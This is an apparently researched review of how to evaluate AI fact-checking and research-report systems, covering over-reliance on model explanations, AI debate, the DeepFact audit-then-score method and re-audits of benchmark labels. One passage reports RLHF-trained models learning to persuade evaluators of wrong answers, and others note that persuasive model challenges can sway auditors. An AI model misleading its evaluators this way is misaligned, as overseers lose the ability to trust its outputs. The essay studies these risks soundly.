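Researchers noticed the danger of persuasive explanations before models wrote research reports. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) reviews earlier experiments in which people and an AI system were about equally accurate. Explanations seemed to make people rely more on the system's predictions, whether these were right or wrong. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si et al., 2023) found the same problem in fact-checking, where 80 crowdworkers trusted ChatGPT's explanations too much when the explanations were wrong.

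Training can make the problem worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that models trained on a reward that tracked correctness imperfectly learned to persuade evaluators even of wrong answers. When the researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers, correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On factual questions, that model's explanations were often so unconvincing that evaluators chose "unsure". How convincing a rationale sounds is therefore a poor guide to whether the verdict is right.

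Jain and colleagues tested which parts of a model's help cause problems. Paid raters without special training in fact-checking judged sentences written by Google's Gemini, with different amounts of information from a checking model. The main comparison covers 280 sentences on which the checking model was unsure and right only about 60% of the time.

Showing raters search results and quoted evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the model had judged correctly. On sentences it had misjudged, accuracy was 61.5% without the evidence and 64.0% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86% when the model was right but significantly lowered it when the model was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score also lowered accuracy in those cases, while a verdict alone had no significant effect. Search results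 without selected quotations did not help, so the benefit seems to have come from picking out the relevant passages.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science news articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Each person had one kind of help. The last column shows the share of wrong answers caught, calculated from the published averages as (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3)/0.6, assuming 30% of answers are wrong.

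| Help | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three retrieved passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 41% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, so a project that checked only that measure could miss a problem with explanations. People who had them accepted nearly every answer, which barely lowered their accuracy because most answers were right. If half the answers had been wrong, the same people would have scored about 69% with explanations and 82% with either passages or the full article.

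The experiment probably overstates the harm an honest helper would do. Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes instead explained why an answer was incorrect. Participants thought a second AI system was checking the answers. The result is closer to what happens when a helper makes a mistake and defends it well.

Passages may also be less useful for checking answers that draw together several parts of an article, such as its main finding or a list of threats to an animal. On these answers, people with the full text were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with passages, though that difference could be chance. Three paragraphs may therefore be enough to check a cohort size, but not a conclusion such as "prevents".

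In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people a model's two most likely answers to hard questions, each with a short explanation. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, when it was wrong. People still tended to fix on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

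Help can also stop being useful as annotators improve. By the last round of Jain and colleagues' study, raters from the same pool had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quoted evidence no longer made a measurable difference to their accuracy. Seeing the evidence together with the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working alone, as we would expect from the inequality above for skilled annotators with a mediocre helper.

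### Two models arguing opposite sides

In a debate, each model has a reason to expose the other's errors, so the judge does not have to find them all. The method works only if it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on 507 people who were not experts in the subjects debated, which included supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, who argued for one statement and answered questions, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

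The improvement within the debate group is fairly good evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs. The comparison with the single adviser is weaker, partly because the debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give and so had more room to improve. The percentages also correspond to groups of only 92 and 80 people, so the difference of about 9 points between their final scores could easily be chance. An accuracy of 57.6% is also far too low for gold labels.

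Accuracy rose to 65.3% when Carro and colleagues pooled the votes of small groups of judges and gave confident judges more weight. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not help. Of the judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74% were right, compared with 61% of all judges in the same analysis. A project could therefore keep the confident judgements and send the rest to a specialist.

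AI debate helped people less when it contradicted what they already believed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19. Debate improved accuracy by 15.2 points among people with mainstream views and by 4.7 points among sceptics.

Jain and colleagues' version of debate, by contrast, made no measurable difference, whether the checking model was right or wrong. Their raters saw two complete analyses of a sentence, one arguing that it was accurate and the other that it was not, and may have ignored them. There was only one turn, so neither side could reply. The raters could also search the web. Carro and colleagues' review of earlier experiments suggests that this access matters, because debate has worked best when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. An annotator who can open Harding and Pruett's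 paper may gain little from two models arguing about it, but could gain more from a debate about whether twenty papers together show prevention.

Replacing the human judge with a weaker model is unreliable. After the two models tested read the same kind of debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

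### Leaving most of the claims to the model

If a model judges claims better than the available annotators, a project could let it label most claims alone. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model annotators on pairs of long factual answers, with errors planted in one answer of each pair. Non-expert people picked the better answer 76.8% of the time, while the best model annotators with web search did so about 80% to 81% of the time.

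The human figure leaves out the 18% of judgements in which people called a tie. If a coin toss had settled those, people would have scored about 72%. Findeis and colleagues suggest that time limits and fatigue may explain the gap. Search raised a simple GPT-4o annotator's score from 63% to 81%, but the same model reached 78% without search when it had more detailed instructions. The comparison does not show that models beat specialists. Choosing the better of two answers is also easier in one respect than labelling every claim, since an annotator only has to spot one of the planted errors.

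A project can also divide the work between the model and human raters. Jain and colleagues' checking model was right on 87.7% of their 1,918 sentences. They kept its labels where it was confident and used the majority vote of human raters on the other 280 sentences. Accuracy rose to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the raters were given quoted evidence. Some of the additional gain with evidence may come from practice, because the raters with evidence worked later. In the final round, practised raters without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%.

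This works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried the same approach with GPT-5-mini on a wider range of questions, and it scored only 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. The model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect sorting could not have added much more than 8.9 points. The participants were not specialists, and a cardiologist checking claims about heart drugs might correct more of the model's mistakes.

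### Rules for using a helper

Annotators should record a label before they see any help. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which requiring a first decision reduced over-reliance on AI advice. Huang and colleagues and Carro and colleagues both collected first judgements, but neither compared the result with a group that saw the help immediately, so the size of the benefit in claim checking is unknown. The unaided round takes a lot of expert time, about two thirds of the total in *DeepFact*. But without a first label, nobody can tell which labels the model's help changed, or whether it improved them.

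The annotator should see the evidence next and the model's verdict last. Experiments by Jain and colleagues and by Irons and colleagues both favour passages over explanations for non-specialists. The case is weaker for specialists, because the *DeepFact* experts saw verdicts and rationales and still kept 19 of the 23 right answers that a wrong verdict contradicted. No experiment tested the full sequence of first label, passages, verdict and final label, but adding the later steps takes little work once the first label is recorded. For claims that combine many findings, the annotator should have the full papers, not only the passages a model chose.

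A project should deliberately make some of the suggestions wrong. It can attach a false verdict and a plausible rationale to some of its known-answer claims, then count how often annotators who were right switch to the false verdict. Using known-answer claims keeps these errors out of the real labels. *DeepFact* had only 23 such cases, all of them accidental. With 50 cases, a rate of 17% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Asking annotators whether they trust the helper is no substitute for this test. Participants in Irons and colleagues' study trusted the explanations no more than the passages, yet accepted far more wrong answers after reading the explanations. The project should repeat the test as annotators gain experience, since the same help can go from useful to harmful.

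The helper should be a different model from the one that wrote the report. Findeis and colleagues asked model annotators to choose between correct solutions to programming problems and failed attempts by GPT-4. Without tools to run the code, annotators built on OpenAI's models picked the correct solution only 26% to 42% of the time, worse than guessing, possibly because models favour text resembling their own. Carro and colleagues found that mixing models also helped. When seven AI judges built on a mix of models discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58% to 64%, while the accuracy of seven copies of one model fell from 51% to 48%.

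Neither result comes from people checking research reports. Models from different companies may also have been trained on the same papers. A new model that reads only the report's references can repeat the report's mistakes, so the helper model should run its own search.

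## Revising the labels when a model disagrees with them

Once annotators have settled their labels, researchers usually treat them as fixed and count every disagreement as the checker's mistake. That is reasonable when the labels are much more accurate than the checker. Suppose every claim is either supported or unsupported, a fraction l of the labels is wrong, the checker errs on a fraction m of claims, and the two kinds of error are independent. Then the label is the wrong one in this share of disagreements:

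l(1 − m) / (l(1 − m) + m(1 − l))

If 2% of the labels are wrong and the checker gets 20% of claims wrong, the label is at fault in only 8% of disagreements. If both are wrong equally often, the label is at fault in half of them, so you can no longer tell from a disagreement which one is wrong. In *DeepFact*, the experts and the first AI agent disagreed on 63 claims with known answers, and the agent was right on 40 of them.

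### Audit first, score afterwards

Huang and colleagues therefore let a model dispute the labels before they score it, a procedure they call Audit-then-Score. Each benchmark entry contains a claim, the report it came from, a label and a rationale.

1. The model labels every claim and writes a rationale for each label.
2. If its label matches the benchmark's, the entry stays as it is.
3. If the labels differ, the model's evidence and rationale go to an auditor, who may be an expert or another model.
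4. The auditor compares the two rationales and accepts the challenge only if the model's is stronger.
5. The accepted labels and rationales replace the old ones in a new version of the benchmark.
6. The model's score is the share of its original labels that match the new version.

Suppose the benchmark labels the claim "brenolide prevents heart failure" as supported, with a rationale that cites the lower admission rate in Harding and Pruett's cohort. The model answers "inconclusive" and quotes a passage showing that doctors gave the drug to healthier patients. If the auditor finds this evidence more convincing than the rationale, the label changes and the model gets the point; otherwise the label stays and the answer is marked wrong.

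The study, much of which was done at Amazon, argues that auditing should be easier than labelling. An expert labelling from scratch has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a judgement, while an auditor compares two cases that are already written. The experts did both jobs, auditing one agent per round.

| Round | Agent that disputed the labels | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Labels correct on known-answer claims |
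|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

Dividing time by claims shows that each claim took a little over half as long in round 1 as in round 0, and about 30% as long in rounds 2 and 3. If round 0, the unaided round, took 17 minutes per claim, round 1 took about nine and rounds 2 and 3 took about five.

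Huang and colleagues attribute the steady rise to increasingly strong agents. But the agents always came in the same order, so the rise could also come from looking at the same claims again. A group that audited the strongest agent first would have helped separate these explanations.

### Auditing fewer disputes, or requiring two auditors

A project with less money might audit only some of the disputes. Huang and colleagues replayed the recorded decisions as if the experts had seen a random fraction of the disputes in each round and left the other labels unchanged. The table gives accuracy on the known-answer claims.

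| Disputes audited | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66.4% | 68.5% | 76.2% |
| 50% | 72.0% | 76.2% | 85.3% |
| 75% | 73.4% | 81.8% | 89.5% |
| 100% | 80.4% | 85.3% | 90.9% |

After three rounds, auditing three quarters of the disputes did almost as well as auditing all of them, with a difference of 1.4 points, or two claims out of 143. Auditing half of the disputes took three rounds to reach the accuracy that full auditing reached in two.

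A stricter rule, which changed a label only if both the expert and an AI auditor accepted the challenge, made little difference to accuracy. The AI auditor blocked some good changes as well as some bad ones. Accuracy rose from 86% to 88% in round 2, a difference of about three claims, and fell from 90.9% to 90.2% in round 3, a difference of about one claim.

Models also did reasonably well as the only auditors. When one agent judged the disputes between its own labels and another agent's, the resulting labels were more accurate on the known-answer claims than the other agent's original labels, even when the weaker agent was the auditor. Swapping the two roles made little difference. Huang and colleagues conclude that the available evidence limits accuracy more than the auditor's skill does, so a benchmark improves mainly when a new agent finds something the earlier ones missed.

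The experts did better than the agent alone in the first audit round, but their contribution in the last round is harder to measure because the agent's and experts' scores aren't directly comparable. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 alone scored 87.2% on all 621 test claims, measured by agreement with labels it had helped to revise. The experts' final score of 90.9% covers only the 143 claims with known answers.

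### How the checkers scored on DeepFact-Bench

The final labels make up DeepFact-Bench. Huang and colleagues ran several checkers on its test claims, all using GPT-4.1, a 2025 model much weaker than current ones. They counted both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported.

| Checker | What it works from | Accuracy | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VERISCORE* | search snippets | 52.5% | negligible |
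| Factcheck-GPT | search snippets | 55.0% | negligible |
| SAFE | search snippets | 55.9% | negligible |
| FIRE | search snippets | 58.5% | negligible |
| SmolAgents | web pages | 68.8% | $0.62 |
| GPT-Researcher | web pages | 69.1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | whole documents | 76.3% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | whole documents | 83.4% | $1.16 |

About 59% of the test claims are supported, so a program that called every claim supported would have matched or beaten all four snippet-based checkers. These checkers tend to label a claim unsupported when no snippet repeats it. *VERISCORE* accepted only 37% of the claims the benchmark labels supported. GPT-Researcher errs in the opposite direction. It accepted 99% of the supported claims but also roughly seven in ten of the unsupported ones, because it treated a source on the right topic as support.

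DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report for context, then writes up to five search queries and summarises the documents it finds. It then queries each document for details the summary left out, and can repeat the search once if the evidence is still insufficient. Checking all the sentences in a 300-sentence report this way would cost about $350, or $63 if the program checked related claims in groups of ten. Its accuracy rose to 87.2% when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1, and fell to 72.5% with Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model.

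### The winning checker helped revise the labels

DeepFact-Eval supplied the challenges in rounds 2 and 3. Whenever an expert accepted one, the label changed to DeepFact-Eval's answer, whether or not that answer was true. None of the other five checkers (the snippet-based ones and GPT-Researcher) beat DeepFact-Eval on the known-answer claims, so Huang and colleagues skipped further audits, which left no way for those checkers to challenge a label. They scored every checker on the existing labels. Any disagreement from those five therefore counted as an error, which is the practice that Audit-then-Score was meant to replace.

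The advantage is limited, though. If the final labels are as accurate on ordinary claims as on the known-answer ones, about 9% of them are wrong. In the worst case, DeepFact-Eval agrees with every wrong label and its rival judges all of those claims correctly. DeepFact-Eval's true accuracy would then be about 74%, compared with about 68% for FIRE and about 78% for GPT-Researcher. So the circularity cannot explain DeepFact-Eval's lead over the snippet-based checkers, but in the worst case it could explain the lead over GPT-Researcher.

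The worst case is unlikely, because DeepFact-Eval also did best on the known-answer claims, whose answers no agent could change. This is better evidence than its lead on the whole benchmark. A simple control would be to also score every checker on the round 1 labels, which were set before DeepFact-Eval disputed any of them.

### Errors that nobody disputes

An audit of disagreements can't find a mistake that the label and the model share. If 100 claims are each either supported or unsupported, and the labels are wrong on 15 and the model on 10, including 4 that both get wrong, the audit will miss those 4 because the label and the model agree on them.

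| | Claims | Do they disagree? | After a perfect audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 79 | no | unchanged |
| Only the label wrong | 11 | yes | label corrected |
| Only the model wrong | 6 | yes | label kept |
| Both wrong | 4 | no | unchanged |

Before the audit, the model agrees with the labels on 83 of 100 claims, so it scores 83%. Both are right on 79 of these claims and wrong on the other 4. A perfect auditor then settles all 17 disagreements correctly and finds that the model was right on 11 of them. The labels are now right on 96 claims, and the model agrees with them on 79 + 11 + 4, so it scores 94%. But the model is right on only 90 claims. The first score was 7 points too low, and the second is 4 points too high because the audit never examined the 4 claims that both the model and the labels got wrong.

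An imperfect auditor can make the score even less accurate. Suppose the model writes persuasively and the auditor accepts three of its six mistaken challenges. The model's score then rises to 97%, while the labels are correct on 93 claims instead of 96.

One of DeepFact-Eval's mistakes shows how such errors arise. A report cited a paper for the claim that some researchers propose training dedicated reward models to evaluate long texts. DeepFact-Eval accepted the claim because a sentence in the cited paper said that another group had proposed such a model. The expert looked up that group's work and found that the group had used existing language models as judges instead of training a reward model. An annotator who stopped at the cited paper would also have accepted the claim, so no dispute would have reached the auditor.

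After the first audit round of *DeepFact*, 16 of the remaining label errors on known-answer claims were errors the agent had also made. By the end only 13 labels were wrong, so later agents must have exposed at least three of these shared errors. The rest could be found only if an agent disagreed with the label.

### What re-audits of older datasets found

Huang and colleagues also ran DeepFact-Eval on three existing datasets and had people examine the claims on which it disagreed with the labels.

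The SciFact test used the 188 claim-and-abstract pairs that the dataset labels as supported or refuted. DeepFact-Eval's verdict matched the label for 159 pairs (84.6%) and differed for 29. In 12 of the 29, the abstract did not justify SciFact's label. One of these 12 claims was that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. SciFact labels it true, but the abstract reports only that common variants of the gene showed no convincing association. A rare mutation was more frequent among patients than controls (0.7% against 0.4%).

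For the other 17, experts compared the rationales from SciFact and DeepFact-Eval without knowing which was which. They could not decide seven cases and preferred the model's answer in four of the remaining ten. Huang and colleagues applied that 40% rate to all 17 cases and counted the model as correct on the 12 with unjustified labels, which gives an estimated accuracy of 94.7%.

That estimate may be too high. An abstract can fail to justify a correct label, so the model was not necessarily right on all 12. If it gets credit for only the four disputed cases that the experts decided in its favour, its accuracy is 86.7%. If it loses credit for only the six they decided against it, its accuracy is 96.8%. All of these figures depend on the 159 undisputed labels being right. Like the 94% in the example above, they would be too high if the model and SciFact share mistakes.

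On Factcheck-Bench, a set of claims from chatbot answers, DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 36 of 200 labels. The researchers relabelled these claims themselves, without seeing the original labels or the model's verdicts, and attributed 32 of the disagreements to problems in the dataset. Some labels were plainly wrong, such as one marking as true the claim that the Supreme Court's *Bruen* decision was seen as a setback for gun rights supporters. Other claims were too subjective to label, such as that China's Olympic success since the 1980s has been "remarkable". The model's estimated accuracy rose from 82% to 93%. Counting all 32 disagreements in its favour would have given 98%, so the researchers evidently counted only about 22.

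The third dataset, ExpertQA, contains sentences from models' answers to questions that experts wrote, together with the experts' ratings of those sentences. DeepFact-Eval's verdicts differed from 90 of 200 ratings. Fourteen of those 90 sentences made no factual claim. Other experts re-examined 30 of the remaining 76 and agreed with DeepFact-Eval's verdict on 28. But these experts could use search engines and language models, so some of them may have relied on tools with the same biases as DeepFact-Eval. ExpertQA also doesn't record why the first experts chose their ratings.

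Other researchers have found many label errors without using DeepFact-Eval. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), Nahum and colleagues used language models to flag doubtful labels in existing datasets and estimated that 6% to 21% of the labels were wrong. They found that correcting for the errors could raise a model's measured performance by up to 15%, and that handling them in the training data improved fine-tuned models by up to 4%. The 6.7% error rate that Seo and colleagues found across 14 fact-checking benchmarks is near the bottom of Nahum and colleagues' range.

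Nahum and colleagues also found that a model's confidence helps indicate whether the model or the label is wrong. When the models were more than 95% confident that a label was wrong, over two thirds of those labels were human errors. A project could use the model's confidence to decide which disputed labels to audit first. It should not let the model overwrite labels, because the model was wrong in up to a third of even these high-confidence cases.

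Models miss real problems as well as reporting false ones. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) had models audit 50 tasks from BIXBench, a test of AI agents on biological data, after experts had revised 17 of them. GPT-5.4 exactly matched half of the experts' findings. When the models were also given short summaries of agents' attempts at the tasks, GPT-5.4's recall stayed about the same, while recall fell for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The extra material was more useful on another benchmark, where the models received the agents' complete programs. These faults were in task design, not factual labels, but the results suggest that a model's failure to object is weak evidence that an entry is sound.

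### Safeguards

The most direct remedy for shared errors is to audit some of the claims on which the label and the model agree. If a random sample of those claims has an error rate r, and the model originally agreed with a share a of the labels, then

true accuracy = score after the audit − a × r

In the worked example, 4 of the 83 agreed claims are wrong, so r is 4.8% and the formula gives 94% − 4%, or 90%. With 1,000 claims in the same proportions, auditing 100 of the 830 agreements would find about five errors and estimate the model's accuracy to within roughly 3.5 points. This assumes the auditor spots every error in the sample, but the *DeepFact* experts working alone missed many. A project could have an unrelated model write the strongest argument against each sampled label and mix these arguments in with the real disputes, so the auditor always has two rationales to compare.

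Auditors should not know which rationale belongs to the benchmark. The *DeepFact* experts were not told how good each agent was, and they knew that both sides could be wrong, but they were judging challenges to their own labels. Some people defend their labels in that position, while others defer to a model's answer because it sounds confident. The SciFact audit avoided this by hiding where each rationale came from. This works only if the two rationales look alike, so someone may have to shorten a model's long, polished answer to the length of an annotator's note.

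Challenges should come from several models, preferably built by different companies and using different search tools. In the worked example, suppose a second model is right on three of the four shared errors and disputes those labels. After another perfect audit, only one label is still wrong and the first model scores 91%, one percentage point above its true accuracy. A project can also deal with the circularity by scoring each model on labels that leave out the changes its own challenges produced.

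Huang and colleagues plan to let models do most of the future auditing. A new checker will trigger an audit only if it beats the current labels on the hidden known-answer claims. Experts will step in again once 5% of the labels have changed (about 31 in the test set). They intend to continue until the labels are right on every known-answer claim. Even with no mistakes on those 143 claims, the true error rate could still be about 2%, and higher on ordinary claims if those are harder. Reusing the same claims to decide which checkers may challenge the labels also makes them a less independent test, so a project should add new ones with each version.

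Because the labels change, a score is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used. Huang and colleagues ask for a published list of accepted changes, and for comparisons over time that either use one frozen version or rescore old outputs on the new one. The record should also name the evidence source and the judging model. Amatya and colleagues compared five training methods on prompts that had no gold answers. Changing any one of the evidence source, the judge or the number of claims required for full recall affected the scores more than any of the methods did.

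Publishing rationales makes labels easier to correct later. SciFact published the sentences behind each label, so the auditors could see immediately that 12 of the 29 disputed labels went beyond their evidence. For ExpertQA, they had to check each claim from scratch.

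## Comparing model-written syntheses with human-written references

Revising labels works when a benchmark consists of separate claims. For literature reviews and encyclopedia articles, researchers often have only a human-written reference on the same subject, and they score the model's text by how closely it matches. This assumes that the human text is better. Since 2024, several studies have tested the assumption by having experts judge both texts, and in some the human text did worse.

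### How a weak reference distorts a score

Suppose a cardiologist writes a short reference review of brenolide and overlooks its largest trial. A model that finds the trial and reports it correctly loses points because the review doesn't mention it. A second model gets full marks for repeating the review, including its mistakes.

Let a be the share of the model's statements that are correct, c the share of those statements on points that the reference covers, and e the share of those points that the reference gets wrong. If the model and the reference never make the same mistake, the share of the model's statements that match the reference is

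a × c × (1 − e)

With a at 93%, c at 60% and e at 15%, the model scores 47%. A perfectly accurate model that covered the same points would score only 51%. A model as accurate as the first, but with a choice of points closer to the cardiologist's (c = 80%), would score 63%. In this example, choosing the same points as the reference affects the score far more than getting them right.

In 2022, Goyal, Li and Durrett found that people preferred GPT-3's news summaries to those of models trained on the standard news datasets, although GPT-3's summaries shared fewer words with the reference summaries. In 2024, Skarlinski and colleagues noted that studies of model-written Wikipedia-style articles still relied on word overlap or on a language model as the judge. They instead had experts grade model-written articles and real Wikipedia articles in the same way.

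### Gene articles by WikiCrow and by Wikipedia's editors

WikiCrow writes articles about human genes. It uses PaperQA2, the search system behind ContraCrow, to answer questions about a gene's structure, function, interactions and role in disease, then joins the answers. For each question, PaperQA2 searches for papers, ranks their passages, has a language model summarise each promising passage and score its relevance, and writes an answer from the best summaries. An article took about eight minutes and cost $4.48 on average.

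Skarlinski and colleagues had WikiCrow write 240 articles on genes that already had a full Wikipedia article. They drew 375 statements from the WikiCrow and Wikipedia articles, shuffled them and gave them to experts without revealing which source each came from. The percentages cover the 340 statements that were valid for grading.

| | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of an article | 1,219 words | 890 words |
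| Valid statements | 171 | 169 |
| Cited and supported | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| Cited but unsupported | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |
| Supported, among statements with a citation | 86.1% | 71.2% |

The researchers sorted the unsupported statements. Some only needed a different citation, often one that appeared elsewhere in the article. The others contradicted their sources, went beyond them or had no support in any of them. WikiCrow's statements had 12 of these more serious errors (7%) and Wikipedia's had 26 (15%). This sorting is weaker evidence than the blind grades because the researchers had also built WikiCrow.

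WikiCrow's articles are longer than Wikipedia's, so each could contain more errors. If both make the same number of statements per word, the average WikiCrow article still has about a quarter fewer unsupported statements than the average Wikipedia article.

The result doesn't show that WikiCrow's articles are better overall. Nobody checked what either set left out, and an article can be accurate but omit the gene's best-known function. Wikipedia's gene articles are also fairly easy to beat, since volunteers write them and their length varies enormously. The result also depends on the search system, since Skarlinski and colleagues expected that GPT-4 writing alone would still invent facts at a high rate.

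### LitQA2 and paid annotators

The same researchers tested PaperQA2 against human annotators on LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions about obscure findings in recent papers. Each answer appears in the body of a paper but not in its abstract, and ideally nowhere else. The nine annotators had a PhD in biology or a related science or were studying for one. Each had a week to answer some of the questions, could use any online tools, and earned $3 to $12 per question, depending on how well they did.

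PaperQA2 was right on 85.2% of the questions it answered, compared with 73.8% for the annotators. Over all the questions, including those left unanswered, it got 66.0% right and the annotators 67.7%, a difference that could easily be chance. These averages imply roughly the following results per 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperQA2 | 66 | 12 | 22 |
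| Annotators | 68 | 24 | 8 |

PaperQA2 got no more questions right than the annotators, but it made half as many mistakes because it declined more often when it had not found the answer. The annotators may have had less reason to decline, because Skarlinski and colleagues asked them to get as many questions right as possible. Guessing was sensible if wrong answers carried no penalty.

The annotators' results also varied a lot. PaperQA2's precision was about 1.2 standard deviations above their average, so the best of the nine may have equalled it. The researchers had tuned PaperQA2 on some of the questions, which could have inflated its score, but it did about as well on 101 questions written after most of the tuning was finished.

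### What experts prefer

In *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in February 2026), scientists compared whole answers instead of single statements. The system answers research questions by searching 45 million open-access papers. It drafts an answer from the passages it retrieves, criticises the draft, searches again if something is missing, and checks that the citations support the text.

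PhD students and postdoctoral researchers wrote the human answers, spending about an hour on each. Sixteen scientists then compared 108 of these answers with the models' answers to the same questions. They preferred OpenScholar's answers 51% of the time when the system ran on a small model trained for the purpose, and 70% of the time when it ran on GPT-4o. They preferred the answers from GPT-4o without OpenScholar's search 32% of the time.

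If each of the 108 questions produced one comparison, the 51% has a margin of error of about 9 points, so it shows no clear preference among the scientists. The 70% does show a preference, but people can prefer an answer for reasons other than accuracy. Asai and colleagues say that OpenScholar's answers did better than the experts' particularly in coverage and organisation. Someone with an hour to write will read a handful of papers, while OpenScholar can draw on many more. A scientist may reasonably prefer an answer that covers ten studies, one of them incorrectly, to an answer that covers four correctly.

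GPT-4o's results suggest that people can prefer an answer that contains many errors. When Asai and colleagues asked it for recent literature without search, it made up 78% to 90% of its citations. Its answers in the comparison may have been about as badly referenced, yet the scientists preferred nearly a third of them to an answer by a person who had read the papers.

### Ten headache specialists

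The human writers did better than the models in *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026). Ten specialists, with an average of 21.9 years of medical experience, each wrote a 200–300-word summary of the literature on one clinical question, such as how to treat cluster headache. Three models (a version of Anthropic's Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) summarised PubMed abstracts on the same questions. Each specialist then judged the four summaries for each of five questions they had not answered themselves, without knowing who had written each summary.

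| | Specialists | Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (out of 10) | 9.14 | 9.12 | 8.16 | 8.56 |
| Completeness | 8.86 | 8.40 | 8.26 | 7.86 |
| Usefulness | 8.14 | 7.34 | 6.60 | 6.12 |

The graders took off one point for each flaw they noticed, so the correctness scores over 50 evaluations amount to about 43 flaws in the specialists' summaries and 44 in Sonnet's. The specialists' summaries lost the fewest points for misreading a source, while Sonnet's lost the fewest for invented content and none for invented citations.

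In 26 of the 50 evaluations (52%), the grader liked the specialist's summary best. Graders were choosing among four summaries, so random picks would have favored the specialist 25% of the time. The 52% is therefore not directly comparable to OpenScholar's 51%, which came from a choice between two answers, where random picks would have given 50%.

The graders' comments partly explain the preference. They valued references to major trials and guidelines, drug doses, and a writer who interpreted the evidence "as a clinician" instead of listing findings. Some of that depends on reading more than abstracts, which the models did not do. The graders also correctly identified the human summary in 32 of the 50 evaluations, far more often than chance, and some may have preferred a summary because they thought a colleague had written it. But one grader who recognized the specialist's summary thought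 GPT-4o's might be more useful because it gave dosing ranges.

Lozano and colleagues, who generated the models' summaries in early 2025, tested only ten questions, so the differences between the specialists and Sonnet are too uncertain to rule out an advantage for either. The result does show that a model can match specialists on error counts and still lose when specialists choose the summary they prefer.

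### Criticisms of scientific papers

Peer review is a different task from writing a synthesis, but it also requires an expert reading of research. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. In the study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from the journals' own referees and three AI reviewers. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether it was significant, then whether the evidence for it was sufficient.

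| | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Sufficient evidence | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

A larger share of GPT-5.2's criticisms were wrong (13.8%, against 7.7% for the best referee), but it scored higher on the composite because more of its correct criticisms were about something important. For factuality work, the relevant column is the first, where the best human is ahead of all three models.

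The composite score also favours a short list. Kim, Yoon and colleagues limited each AI reviewer to five criticisms per paper, while the referees could write as many as they liked and often included small points about wording or figures. Small points lower a referee's average even when they are correct and the author is glad to have them. The best referees' criticisms received 544 ratings that passed all three tests and GPT-5.2's received 259, so an author would have got about twice as many good criticisms from the referee. Kim, Yoon and colleagues consider the limit a handicap for the models, and it is one if the aim is to find as many problems as possible.

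When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2's to be at least as good as the best referee's on 48.6% of papers. This comparison may have favored the referee, because the same scientists chose the best referee after rating the criticisms.

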